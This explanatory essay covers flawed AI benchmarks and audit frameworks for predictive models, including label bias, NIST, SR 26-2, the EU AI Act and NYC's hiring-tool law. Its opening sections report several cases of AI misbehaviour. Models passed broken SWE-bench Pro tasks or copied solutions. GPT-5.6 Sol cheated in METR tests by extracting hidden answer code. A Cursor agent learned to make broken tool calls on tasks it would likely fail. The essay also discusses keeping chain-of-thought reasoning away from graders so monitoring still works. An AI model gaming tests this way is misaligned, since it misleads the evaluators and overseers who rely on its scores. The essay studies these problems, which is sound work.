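The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means that a model passed 587 of the 731 tasks, but by the lower estimate of broken tasks, only 531 were sound. So the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. It could have passed some with an incomplete solution and others by guessing or remembering what the tests required. The score can't show how the model passed the broken tasks, or how many of the sound ones it solved.

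The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. It traced many of SWE-bench Pro's flaws to the use of old software repairs. Programmers had written the tests for those repairs to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion, and never meant them to judge every possible solution.

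### Three time horizons for one model

Even when evaluators know that a model has cheated, they have to decide how to score it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that this is not how long a model can run. It is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all based on the same tests:

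| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR notes that the instructions it gives a model can also affect how often the model cheats.

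METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is whether the model did the work. But a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task without cheating, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable. The upper limit is then 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the remaining data put little limit on how high the true value might be.

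METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge whether the model was dangerous. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had supplied those scores and, under a confidentiality agreement, had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says it did not change its conclusions because of this review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

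### Keeping a monitoring signal out of training

METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had found and shared incidents in which the model misbehaved or tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR reasons that a company able to catch these would probably also catch more serious problems. It partly credits OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary evaluation before release could not establish whether it had, because the evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

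OpenAI has since included this separation in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, which sets out initial guidelines for the safety evidence that developers should have before they continue training their most advanced models with reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that the automated graders that score a model's work during training should not see the model's written reasoning. If rewards depend on that reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, and people who monitor the model lose evidence about what it is doing.

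A drawback of the separation is that a grader that cannot see the reasoning may reward a correct answer that the model reached by cheating. The separation can also fail by accident. Graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of earlier OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment that mostly agrees with OpenAI's own analysis.

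## What do existing audit frameworks ask about a metric?

OpenAI wrote its own guideline for keeping a monitoring signal out of training. An auditor who examines a benefits office or an insurer usually takes the criteria from a law, a standard or a regulator's guidance. Five questions show whether such a text would lead an auditor to the problems of a multi-role metric:

- Must the organisation name its target construct?
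- Must it justify the label as a stand-in for that target?
- Must it disclose what else it uses the metric for, such as staff targets?
- Must it have independent evidence, meaning data on outcomes that neither the model nor the people rewarded on the metric could select or influence?
- Must it re-examine the metric itself after deployment?

The benefits office could answer the first question, but it would do badly on the others.

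### Who has to follow these texts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework consists of short descriptions of what an organisation should achieve. An online playbook explains each one and suggests actions, and its part on metrics is NIST's *Measure*. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces a revision of the framework, and the playbook will follow. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that nine trade groups asked the Commerce Department in February to keep the core structure while it makes "targeted modifications" to suit the administration's AI policy. In August NIST published a draft method for evaluating AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments until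 6 October.

American banks had official guidance on statistical models long before that. SR 11-7, from 2011, was the best-known version until April 2026, when three bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from one of the three regulators, says they plan to ask for information about how banks use such systems.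 It also withdraws a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding law. Its most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Those requirements were due to start applying in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

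ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation conforms, but the certificate covers the management system, not any particular model. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, wrote its 2021 AI accountability framework largely for auditors. The framework pairs each recommended practice with questions to ask and procedures to carry out.

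### What the clauses contain

The five texts compare as follows. The EU entries refer to the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Text | Target construct | Label | Other uses of the metric | Independent evidence | Re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and playbook | Suggests showing that a proxy measures its concept (MEASURE 2.5) | Suggests documenting the assumptions behind proxies (2.5) | Touches on evaluators' incentives (1.3) | Independent assessors (1.3); new ground truth when available (2.4) | Regular assessment of the metrics themselves (1.2) |
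| Federal Reserve guidance SR 26-2 | Statement of the model's purpose (section IV) | Review of data selection (V) | New uses of the model (IV); conflicting incentives (VI) | Independent experts (III); real-world outcomes (V) | Monitoring of the model's performance (V) |
| EU AI Act | Intended purpose (Annex IV, point 1(a)) | Assumptions about what the data measure (Article 10(2)(d)) | Only what the system is designed to optimise for (Annex IV, point 2(b)) | Origin of the data (Article 10(2)(b)) | Monitoring of performance (Article 72); some feedback loops (Article 15(4)) |
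| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements and intended use (A.6.2.2, A.9.4) | Data quality (A.7.4) | No separate control | Impartial internal auditors (9.2) | Monitoring methods that give valid results (9.1) |
| GAO framework | Clear goals (practice 1.1) | Reliability of data and choice of variables (2.2, 2.4) | No separate practice | Documented data sources (2.1) | Whether the system is still useful (4.4) |

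NIST comes closest to asking whether a metric measures what it is supposed to measure. Its playbook warns that development teams often build proxies for things nobody can observe directly, such as honesty or a propensity to commit crime, and advises them to demonstrate construct validity. But the framework itself only expects an organisation to demonstrate that its system is "valid and reliable" and to document how far the results generalise. The benefits office could claim to have shown that its system is valid and reliable by presenting a high AU-ROC on past checks.

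Article 10(2)(d) of the EU Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. If the Act applied to the benefits office's model, the developer would have to write down that "overpayment found" represents a wrong payment. Annex IV also requires the developer to describe what the system is designed to optimise for and explain why its performance metrics are appropriate. A careful reader comparing these statements could notice that the model looks only for overpayments, although the office is supposed to pay the right amount. Article 10(2)(d) does not prescribe a test of the assumption, such as having a second officer recheck the claims.

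SR 26-2 relies more on "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's output with what later happened. This is useful when a model is simply wrong, but it would not catch the problem in the earlier lending example, where the bank's own interest rates made its predictions come true. The bank also has no outcome for applicants it turned down. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a prediction that harms borrowers without costing the bank anything could be missed.

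Its definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation. The benefits office's scoring model would count as a model, but the find rate on the board's slide would not, because it is one number divided by another. A team could follow the guidance closely for the scores and never apply it to the figure that managers use to judge them.

### The uses nobody has to list

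None of the clauses in the table requires an organisation to list every use of a metric. SR 26-2 recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new purpose, which would cover using a default-prediction model to set credit limits. A bonus for staff whose customers match the model's predictions is a new use of the metric, but the model may not have changed. The guidance also mentions conflicting incentives, but its example is a conflict between a model's developers and its validators.

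NIST suggests asking whether evaluators have incentives to identify risks, and using user feedback to investigate how metrics interact with the organisation around them. An auditor could take the second suggestion as a reason to ask about staff targets, but this method is indirect and depends on users knowing about the targets and being willing to talk.

The EU Act has a different gap. It makes the provider, usually the company that develops a system, responsible for the technical documentation. The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, has its own duties, such as monitoring the system and assigning people to oversee it. A software company could truthfully document that its model is designed to predict how long patients stay in a nursing home. If an insurer buys the model and tells its staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, the software company may never find out,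 and its documentation would still look complete.

ISO/IEC 42001 may even encourage an organisation to combine the roles. Clause 6.2 calls for AI objectives that are measurable where practicable, and for monitoring progress towards them. Clause 9.1 calls for evaluating the management system's performance. An organisation is free to use one number for both, which would save work.

### Independent people and independent data

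Several of the texts address independence, but mostly the independence of people. SR 26-2 recommends "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. NIST recommends that assessors include people who did not build the system. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to choose internal auditors in a way that keeps the audit impartial.

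An independent auditor may still work from data that isn't independent. If the benefits office hired an outside statistician to check its model, she would have no stake in the result, but she would see only the 1,000 claims that the model selected, with entries by officers who are rewarded for finding overpayments. A junior employee of the office could produce better evidence about missed overpayments if he could draw a random sample from all 20,000 claims.

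NIST's playbook suggests comparing a system's output with newly collected "ground-truth information", the recorded facts against which people judge a prediction. Whether this helps depends on how the cases are selected. Next month's checks will produce new results, but the model will have selected the claims for those checks too.

### Monitoring with a metric or re-examining it

SR 26-2 and Article 72 of the EU Act are mainly about monitoring, which can reveal that a model's performance has slipped. An organisation that reports its find rate every month is monitoring its system, but it is not re-examining whether the find rate is still a meaningful measure, and the monthly results can look excellent even after it has stopped being one.

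The NIST playbook makes the distinction more clearly. It recommends regularly assessing whether existing metrics are effective, developing new ones if they are not, and keeping a record of metrics that the organisation considered but did not use. It also suggests investigating feedback loops whenever a metric differs between testing and production, which would apply to a rise as well as a fall. If the benefits office's find rate rose from 20% to 30%, the playbook would give someone a reason to ask why, even though the board was pleased.

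The Australian government's standard for its agencies goes further in *Statement 12*, which requires them to select several complementary metrics and warns that relying on a single one could create false confidence. It recommends, but does not require, that agencies reconsider this selection over the system's life and keep verifying that the metrics correctly reflect errors and successes.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act deals with feedback loops directly, but only in systems that continue to learn after deployment. Their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. It is unclear whether this covers a model that an office retrains once a year and installs as a new version. The article also seems not to cover a loop in which a manager checks group A more often because last year's finds were in that group, since this can happen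 with a model that does not learn after deployment.

### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 sets a much more specific requirement. Under section 20-871 of the city's Administrative Code, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

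For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median for all candidates.

Suppose a company wants support staff who solve customers' problems. It trains a tool on supervisors' past reviews, but the supervisors gave their best marks to people who ended calls quickly. Of 500 women who apply, the tool selects 100, or 20%. Of 400 men, it selects 76, or 19%. The impact ratio for men is 0.19 / 0.20 = 0.95, which suggests almost equal treatment. The tool may still have selected the men and women who are worst at solving problems, because the formula includes neither the label nor anyone's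 performance after being hired. A lottery would also produce a ratio close to 1 if enough people applied.

The ratio can still show when to look for a cause, as it would if the tool had selected 20% of the women and 8% of the men, a ratio of 0.4. Under US federal guidelines issued in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 was generally treated as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer could be asked to show that its test was valid for the job. Local Law 144 requires the ratio to be calculated but doesn't require the employer to show that the tool is valid for the job. It also sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.4 can have a published audit that complies with the law.

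On the five questions, the law requires an independent auditor and a new calculation each year, but it does not require the employer to name a target, justify a label or disclose other uses of the score. The auditor normally works with records of how employers have used the tool, but may use test data if there are too few records.

Many employers have apparently not published even the ratio. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. The researchers could not conclude that the others broke the law, because an employer has considerable discretion to decide that its tool falls outside the definition, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it has a tool.

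In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. These findings are good evidence that enforcement was weak. Better enforcement would produce more published ratios but would not change the formula used to calculate them.

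### What published audits examine

Frameworks only partly explain what auditors check. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed research on AI audits that cover more than the model, such as how doctors use a diagnostic tool's advice. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added papers from their own collection, which gave them 4,259 documents. After removing duplicates, three reviewers screened the titles and abstracts, and two votes decided whether a document got a full reading. The researchers included 58 documents and coded what each audit examined, who took part and what it produced.

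Technical performance was the most common subject, covered in 40 of the 58 documents (69.0%). Most of these evaluations measured the model, using figures such as accuracy, and many then treated the result as the performance of the whole system. One paper claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only model-level figures such as sensitivity, the share of real cases that a model detects. Only four documents (6.9%) assessed whether the audited organisation had made clear who has the authority to make or overrule decisions.

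The review excluded audits that examined only the model, so it cannot show how common those are among AI audits in general. Even among the audits it included, the most common measurements were of the model. About two-thirds of the documents proposed or outlined an audit method rather than applying an existing one, so the review is better evidence of what researchers recommend than of what auditors do for clients. It also covers only documents in English, mostly from academic databases.

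Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, give a figure without that selection. They collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 research papers, and found that 57.3% assessed the model and 42.6% its output, with some measures counted under both. As Davis and colleagues note, only about 3% assessed the full system. No one had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Researchers proposed these measures, and nobody knows how often auditors use them. The two reviews share authors, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate teams would be.

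### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor can ask all five questions and still have no way to check the answers. Each needs a different kind of access:

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| What is the target construct? | Policies, legal duties and design documents; interviews with managers and affected people |
| Is the label justified? | Instructions to the people who record outcomes, a sample of case files, the training data and the training code |
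| What else does the organisation use the metric for? | Staff targets, bonus rules, disciplinary records, contracts and board reports |
| Is there independent evidence? | Records from another body, or the power to order new checks |
| Does the metric still mean the same? | Past versions of the metric and model, and data from before deployment |

An auditor can often establish the target from documents alone. For the label, the auditor also needs to know what happened to the data before training, which the training code can show when the documentation doesn't. For example, Cursor's coding agent learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, because the company discarded examples with broken calls. An auditor who received only the remaining training data would see properly labelled tasks but not the rule that removed the failures.

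Staff targets are rarely in the technical files, so the auditor has to ask the human resources department or the employees about them. An engineer may be able to explain every line of the model's code without knowing that a regional manager ranks employees by the model's output.

The naviHealth lawsuit shows that what an auditor can find out depends on the kind of access she has. The court ordered the company to produce staff records, and from these she could probably establish whether length of stay was a staff target. It would be much harder to find out, without the tool's data, whether stays shortened because of that target were later used as training labels.

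Even the organisation that uses a model may lack access to parts that came from an outside supplier. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank might not receive a supplier's code, data or methods, and recommends that it still validate the product and monitor its outcomes. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca in which the auditors had this problem because outside partners had supplied training data and models. Nearly three-quarters of the audits in their review were internal. They suggest this is largely because employees can see data and model settings that outsiders can't. They consider trade secrets a poor excuse for withholding access, because regulators of medical devices and auditors of ordinary IT systems get full access despite similar concerns.

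The EU AI Act gives public authorities more access than most private auditors can expect. Under Article 74, the authorities that supervise high-risk systems can obtain the documentation and the training, validation and test data. They can also get the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient. The article doesn't mention staff targets or bonus rules, although an authority's general powers to demand documents may cover them.

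### Procedure or meaning?

Critics can argue that these frameworks only test whether an organisation followed a procedure, so a meaningless metric can pass. Defenders can reply that the general wording also lets an auditor examine whether the metric is meaningful. The benefits office example shows that both are right, because the same text allows either kind of audit.

One auditor finds a statement that the model's purpose is to detect overpayments, a written assumption that officers' entries represent overpayments, and a monthly report in which the find rate matches the forecast. People outside the development team have reviewed all of it, so she concludes that everything is in order. A second auditor reads the same file and asks why the purpose is to detect overpayments when the office has a duty to pay the right amount. He also wants evidence for the assumption, perhaps from a statistical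 test of the labels or a recheck of randomly chosen claims. Both auditors can cite Article 10(2)(d) or MEASURE 2.5. However, the first audit is cheaper and more welcome to the office, which chooses the auditor when it commissions an audit.

There are good reasons for general wording. The same framework may have to cover a sepsis alarm and a mortgage model, and no single test of validity suits both. Researchers have also agreed on few thresholds that a regulator could adopt. Rismani and colleagues found explicit criteria for interpreting the result in only 26.9% of the measures they collected. Local Law 144 avoided vagueness by prescribing a formula, but the formula does not include the label. A written assumption can also give a claimant's lawyer or a journalist something definite to disprove later.

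The reply is most convincing about the target and the label, because at least three of the texts contain a clause an auditor can quote to ask what a proxy is supposed to measure. It's much weaker for other uses of the metric and for independent evidence. If an auditor cited the sentence in SR 26-2 about conflicting incentives to demand the office's bonus rules, a manager could reasonably answer that the sentence is about developers and validators. Standards bodies could close that gap without settling difficult questions about validity. They could require each organisation to list every target, payment and report that depends on the metric, and an auditor could compare the list with the personnel files and board papers.

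## How can an auditor test whether a label measures what it is meant to?

The second auditor wanted evidence that "overpayment found" represents a wrong payment. The best-known evidence of this kind comes from American health care, where *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that hospitals were choosing patients for extra care with an algorithm that predicted how much each patient would cost. University teachers now use the study as a standard case, including Stoyanovich and Wood in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* and Autor (2025) in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*.

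### A health programme that predicted costs

The algorithm helps select patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. It uses a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

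The researchers had the scores, inputs, label and later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, far more data than most outside auditors get. They compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

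The scores underestimated how ill Black patients were, but checking them against the label, cost, would not have revealed this. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, $5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score. The label itself understated Black patients' illness, because among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination.

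A comparison of selection rates, like the one New York City requires for hiring tools, would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the algorithm would have seemed to favour them.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients on the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Nobody observed this change in a real programme, and the 46.5% figure depends on using the number of chronic conditions to measure need.

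The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on different labels: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Each model also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. Their performance differed most on costs, where patients above the 97th percentile accounted for 16.5% of all spending when the model predicted total costs and 12.1% when it predicted chronic conditions. But the Black share of those patients was 14.1% with the total-cost label and 26.7% with the chronic-condition label. A team that looked only at predictive performance could easily have treated the choice of label as a minor technical detail.

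Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. This shows that a better label was available, but not how many hospitals used it.

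### Where label errors come from

Cost was a poor label because it differed systematically from need. Labels can also go wrong because of earlier decisions. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish five sources of error, which the following table illustrates with cases from earlier in this account:

| Source of error | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the target | Cost of care in place of need |
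| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | A drug prevents the heart attack that the model predicted |
| Selective labels | The decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome | Nobody checks 19,000 of the 20,000 claims |
| Selection bias | Facts about the case influenced the earlier decision | Officers check group A more often, so its claims dominate the data |
| Confounding | Something the model cannot see influenced both the decision and the outcome | Judges release defendants whose relatives came to court |

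Measurement error can affect any label. The other four problems arise only when the decision affects the outcome or whether anyone observes it. A bail model can have all four, but a model that estimates the calories in a photographed meal has none of them, because the estimate doesn't change the meal.

The right test depends on the source of the problem. If an auditor finds that officers misread the rules, a second officer can recheck the files, but rechecking can't show how a jailed defendant would have behaved after release. The tests below deal mainly with measurement error, so an auditor who applies them to a bail model still has to address the other four sources.

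Guerdan and colleagues also recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which needs no data. The auditor imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what problems would remain. At the benefits office, a perfect forecast of officers' entries would still leave out every underpayment. This problem is in the label, so a more accurate model would not fix it.

### Comparing several labels

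Obermeyer and colleagues compared one model with several outcomes, a method that Guerdan and colleagues call outcome cross-validation. The benefits office could do the same with a random sample of claims not used in training. Its auditor would first ask experienced officers and claimants' advisers which outcomes they would accept as signs of a wrong payment. They might suggest an overpayment above £500, an overpayment that a second officer confirmed, and an underpayment.

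She would then sort the claims by score and count how often each outcome occurred at each score level. Suppose officers recorded an overpayment in 40% of the highest-scoring tenth and 4% of the lowest-scoring tenth, but confirmed overpayments above £500 occurred in 3% of both. The scores would help officers find small overpayments but not large ones. Next she would compare groups of claimants with equal scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients. Finally, she would train the same kind of model on each label and count the claims that the change of label moved on or off the officers' list.

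Sometimes a label combines two outcomes that an auditor should count separately. Coston (2026) describes a British example in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect benefit fraud, which requires intent, something hard to establish from a file. Its label was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, so honest mistakes counted along with fraud. Coston cites Guardian reports that the algorithm made systematically more errors for some groups, with differences by age and disability.

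If 1,000 inaccurate claims consisted of 100 frauds and 900 mistakes, a model could miss every fraud and still find 90% of the positive labels. An auditor would see this by comparing the model's scores with proven fraud and honest mistakes separately. The combined label is reasonable if the department only wants to correct payments, but not if it treats flagged people as suspected fraudsters. The Guardian's reports date from 2024, so the label may have changed since then.

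### Does the model predict something it shouldn't?

An auditor who compares outcomes by eye must decide how large a difference is worrying. Coston proposes a statistical test for one specific fault. The analyst names one or more permissible outcomes, each a reasonable stand-in for the target, and an impermissible outcome that the model should not be predicting. The impermissible outcome can be a characteristic such as race, or a different condition, such as chronic pain when the model is supposed to diagnose depression.

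A valid model may still predict the impermissible outcome to some extent, because the two can be correlated in the world. Coston therefore compares the model's average loss, or penalty for error, on each outcome. Let E[L̃] be the expected loss for the impermissible outcome and E[Lⱼ] the expected loss for permissible outcome j. Then

loss discriminance: E[L̃] > E[Lⱼ] for every permissible outcome j

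loss indiscriminance: E[L̃] ≤ E[Lⱼ] for at least one permissible outcome j

A model passes if the data provide strong evidence against indiscriminance. With one permissible outcome, the test has four steps:

1. On a separate set of cases, fit a curve that turns the model's score into a probability of each outcome. This is Platt scaling, a form of calibration. The same score might correspond to a 50% chance of good grades and a 95% chance of being white.
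2. For each remaining case, calculate the loss for the permissible outcome and for the impermissible one.
3. Subtract the permissible loss from the impermissible loss.
4. Use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the positive ones with the negative ones. The model passes if the p-value is no higher than a limit set in advance, usually 5%.

When cases have several permissible outcomes, the analyst ranks the losses within each case and tests whether the impermissible outcome tends to rank among the worst.

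Coston tried this on data about American law students. An ordinary model predicted whether their first-year grades would be above the median from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam, which is required to practise law. The model passed the test for gender, with a p-value close to 0. It failed for race, which the data recorded only as white or non-white, with a p-value close to 1. Another model, trained to hide race from an opponent that tried to detect it, also failed.

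Without the calibration step, both models appeared to pass the race test. About half the students had above-median grades, while 93% were white, so a score near 0.5 is a poor estimate of the probability that a student is white. The scores may still contain a lot of information about race, which calibration makes visible.

But calibration doesn't remove the effect of the 93%, although Coston intends it to. Suppose a model's scores are random numbers. Platt scaling would then give every student a 93% chance of being white, and the average log loss, one of the penalties Coston uses, would be

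−0.93 × ln 0.93 − 0.07 × ln 0.07 = 0.25

For an outcome that half the students have, random scores give a log loss of 0.69. So a model with no information about race would have a lower loss for race than for grades, and would fail the test. An auditor can check for this by first running the test on random scores. If those also fail, the result for the real model means little.

The ordinary law school model seems to contain information about race. Its AU-ROC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race, 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for passing the bar exam. There is much weaker evidence that the model trained to hide race contains such information. Its scores had a correlation of 0.10 with race and 0.14 to 0.21 with the permissible outcomes.

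Coston also tested COMPAS, an American risk score, on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The permissible outcome was a new arrest within two years, which she used only for illustration because arrest is a doubtful stand-in for crime. The impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS passed neither test. For age, the p-value was close to 1, but fewer than a third of the defendants were under 25, so the problem with uncommon outcomes applies here too. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the first limit of 0.025. Coston set that limit using Holm's correction, which kept the overall chance of a false pass across the two tests at 5%.

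If Coston had tested only race, the limit would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed. An analyst could therefore influence the result by choosing which tests to run after seeing the data. Coston recommends fixing the list of models and impermissible outcomes beforehand, and warns against changing a model repeatedly until it passes.

### Why a failure to pass is inconclusive

The test limits the chance that a faulty model passes. It does not limit the chance that a sound model fails to pass, which can be high when there are few cases. Suppose an auditor tests 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones on small samples. At a limit of 5%, about 5 of the faulty models pass. If the samples are large enough to recognise only 40 of the sound models, the results are:

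| | Pass | Don't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 5 | 95 |
| Sound models | 40 | 60 |

Of the 45 models that pass, 40 are sound, but so are 60 of the 155 that don't pass (39%). A model that doesn't pass therefore has a 61% chance of being faulty. People often confuse this with the 95% chance that a faulty model doesn't pass.

Coston advises developers to collect more data first and, if the model still doesn't pass, to reconsider the label and perhaps whether they should be predicting this outcome at all. The test rightly requires a vendor who wants to sell a model to show that it predicts the permitted outcomes better, but it is much less useful to a critic who wants to prove that a model is faulty.

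### How wrong would the label have to be?

Auditors often suspect that a label contains errors but don't know how many. They can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how many errors it would take to overturn a conclusion.

Suppose the benefits office checks 500 random claims in group A and 500 in group B. Officers record overpayments in 30% of A's claims and 20% of B's, and the manager concludes that A has more. Let r be the recorded rate and p the true rate. Let f be the share of correct claims in which officers wrongly record an overpayment, and m the share of overpaid claims that they miss. Then

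r = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p)

p = (r − f) / (1 − m − f)

Assume at first that officers miss nothing and that B's labels are accurate. A's true rate then depends on f:

| Correct claims in A that officers wrongly record as overpaid | True overpayment rate in A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0% |
| 5% | 26.3% |
| 10% | 22.2% |
| 12.5% | 20.0% |
| 15% | 17.6% |

The manager's conclusion holds as long as f is below 12.5%. If f were 12.5%, 50 of the 150 overpayments recorded in A would be wrong. To check whether f is that high, the auditor could ask a second officer to review 60 of A's recorded overpayments, chosen at random, without seeing who made the first decision. If the second officer disagrees with only 5 of them, false entries alone are very unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

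Officers may also miss overpayments in B, perhaps because its claims have longer files. If they miss a third of them, B's true rate is 30%, the same as A's recorded rate. Smaller errors in both groups can together have the same effect. If 5% of A's correct claims have false entries and officers miss 24% of B's overpayments, the true rate is 26.3% in both groups. An analysis that varies one error at a time would make the conclusion look safer than it is. Guerdan and colleagues mention a published method that calculates how much label error would invalidate a fairness comparison, and call for methods that handle several sources of error together.

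The auditor still needs a basis for the range of errors. If she assumes that f is at most 5% because the office's manager told her so, the analysis rests only on the manager's opinion. A small recheck gives her a better limit.

### When an informative feature makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when a label is a proxy, a feature (one of the model's inputs) can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of the true outcome. Developers' usual practice of including every feature that improves a model's predictions can therefore backfire.

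Two people have three past arrests each. One lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, the other in a lightly policed one. If people in both neighbourhoods commit crimes at the same rate, the first person has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer crimes there to collect three arrests, and is therefore less likely to offend again. But heavy policing makes a new arrest more likely for anyone who offends. A model trained on arrests therefore associates the heavily policed neighbourhood with higher risk, even though people there are less likely to reoffend than people with the same record in the other neighbourhood.

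Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a criterion. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, Z the feature in question and X the model's other features. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving out Z reduces the average squared error on Y whenever

the average of Cov(Y, Z | X) and the average of Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs

Cov means covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Dropping Z also helps if the first average is zero.

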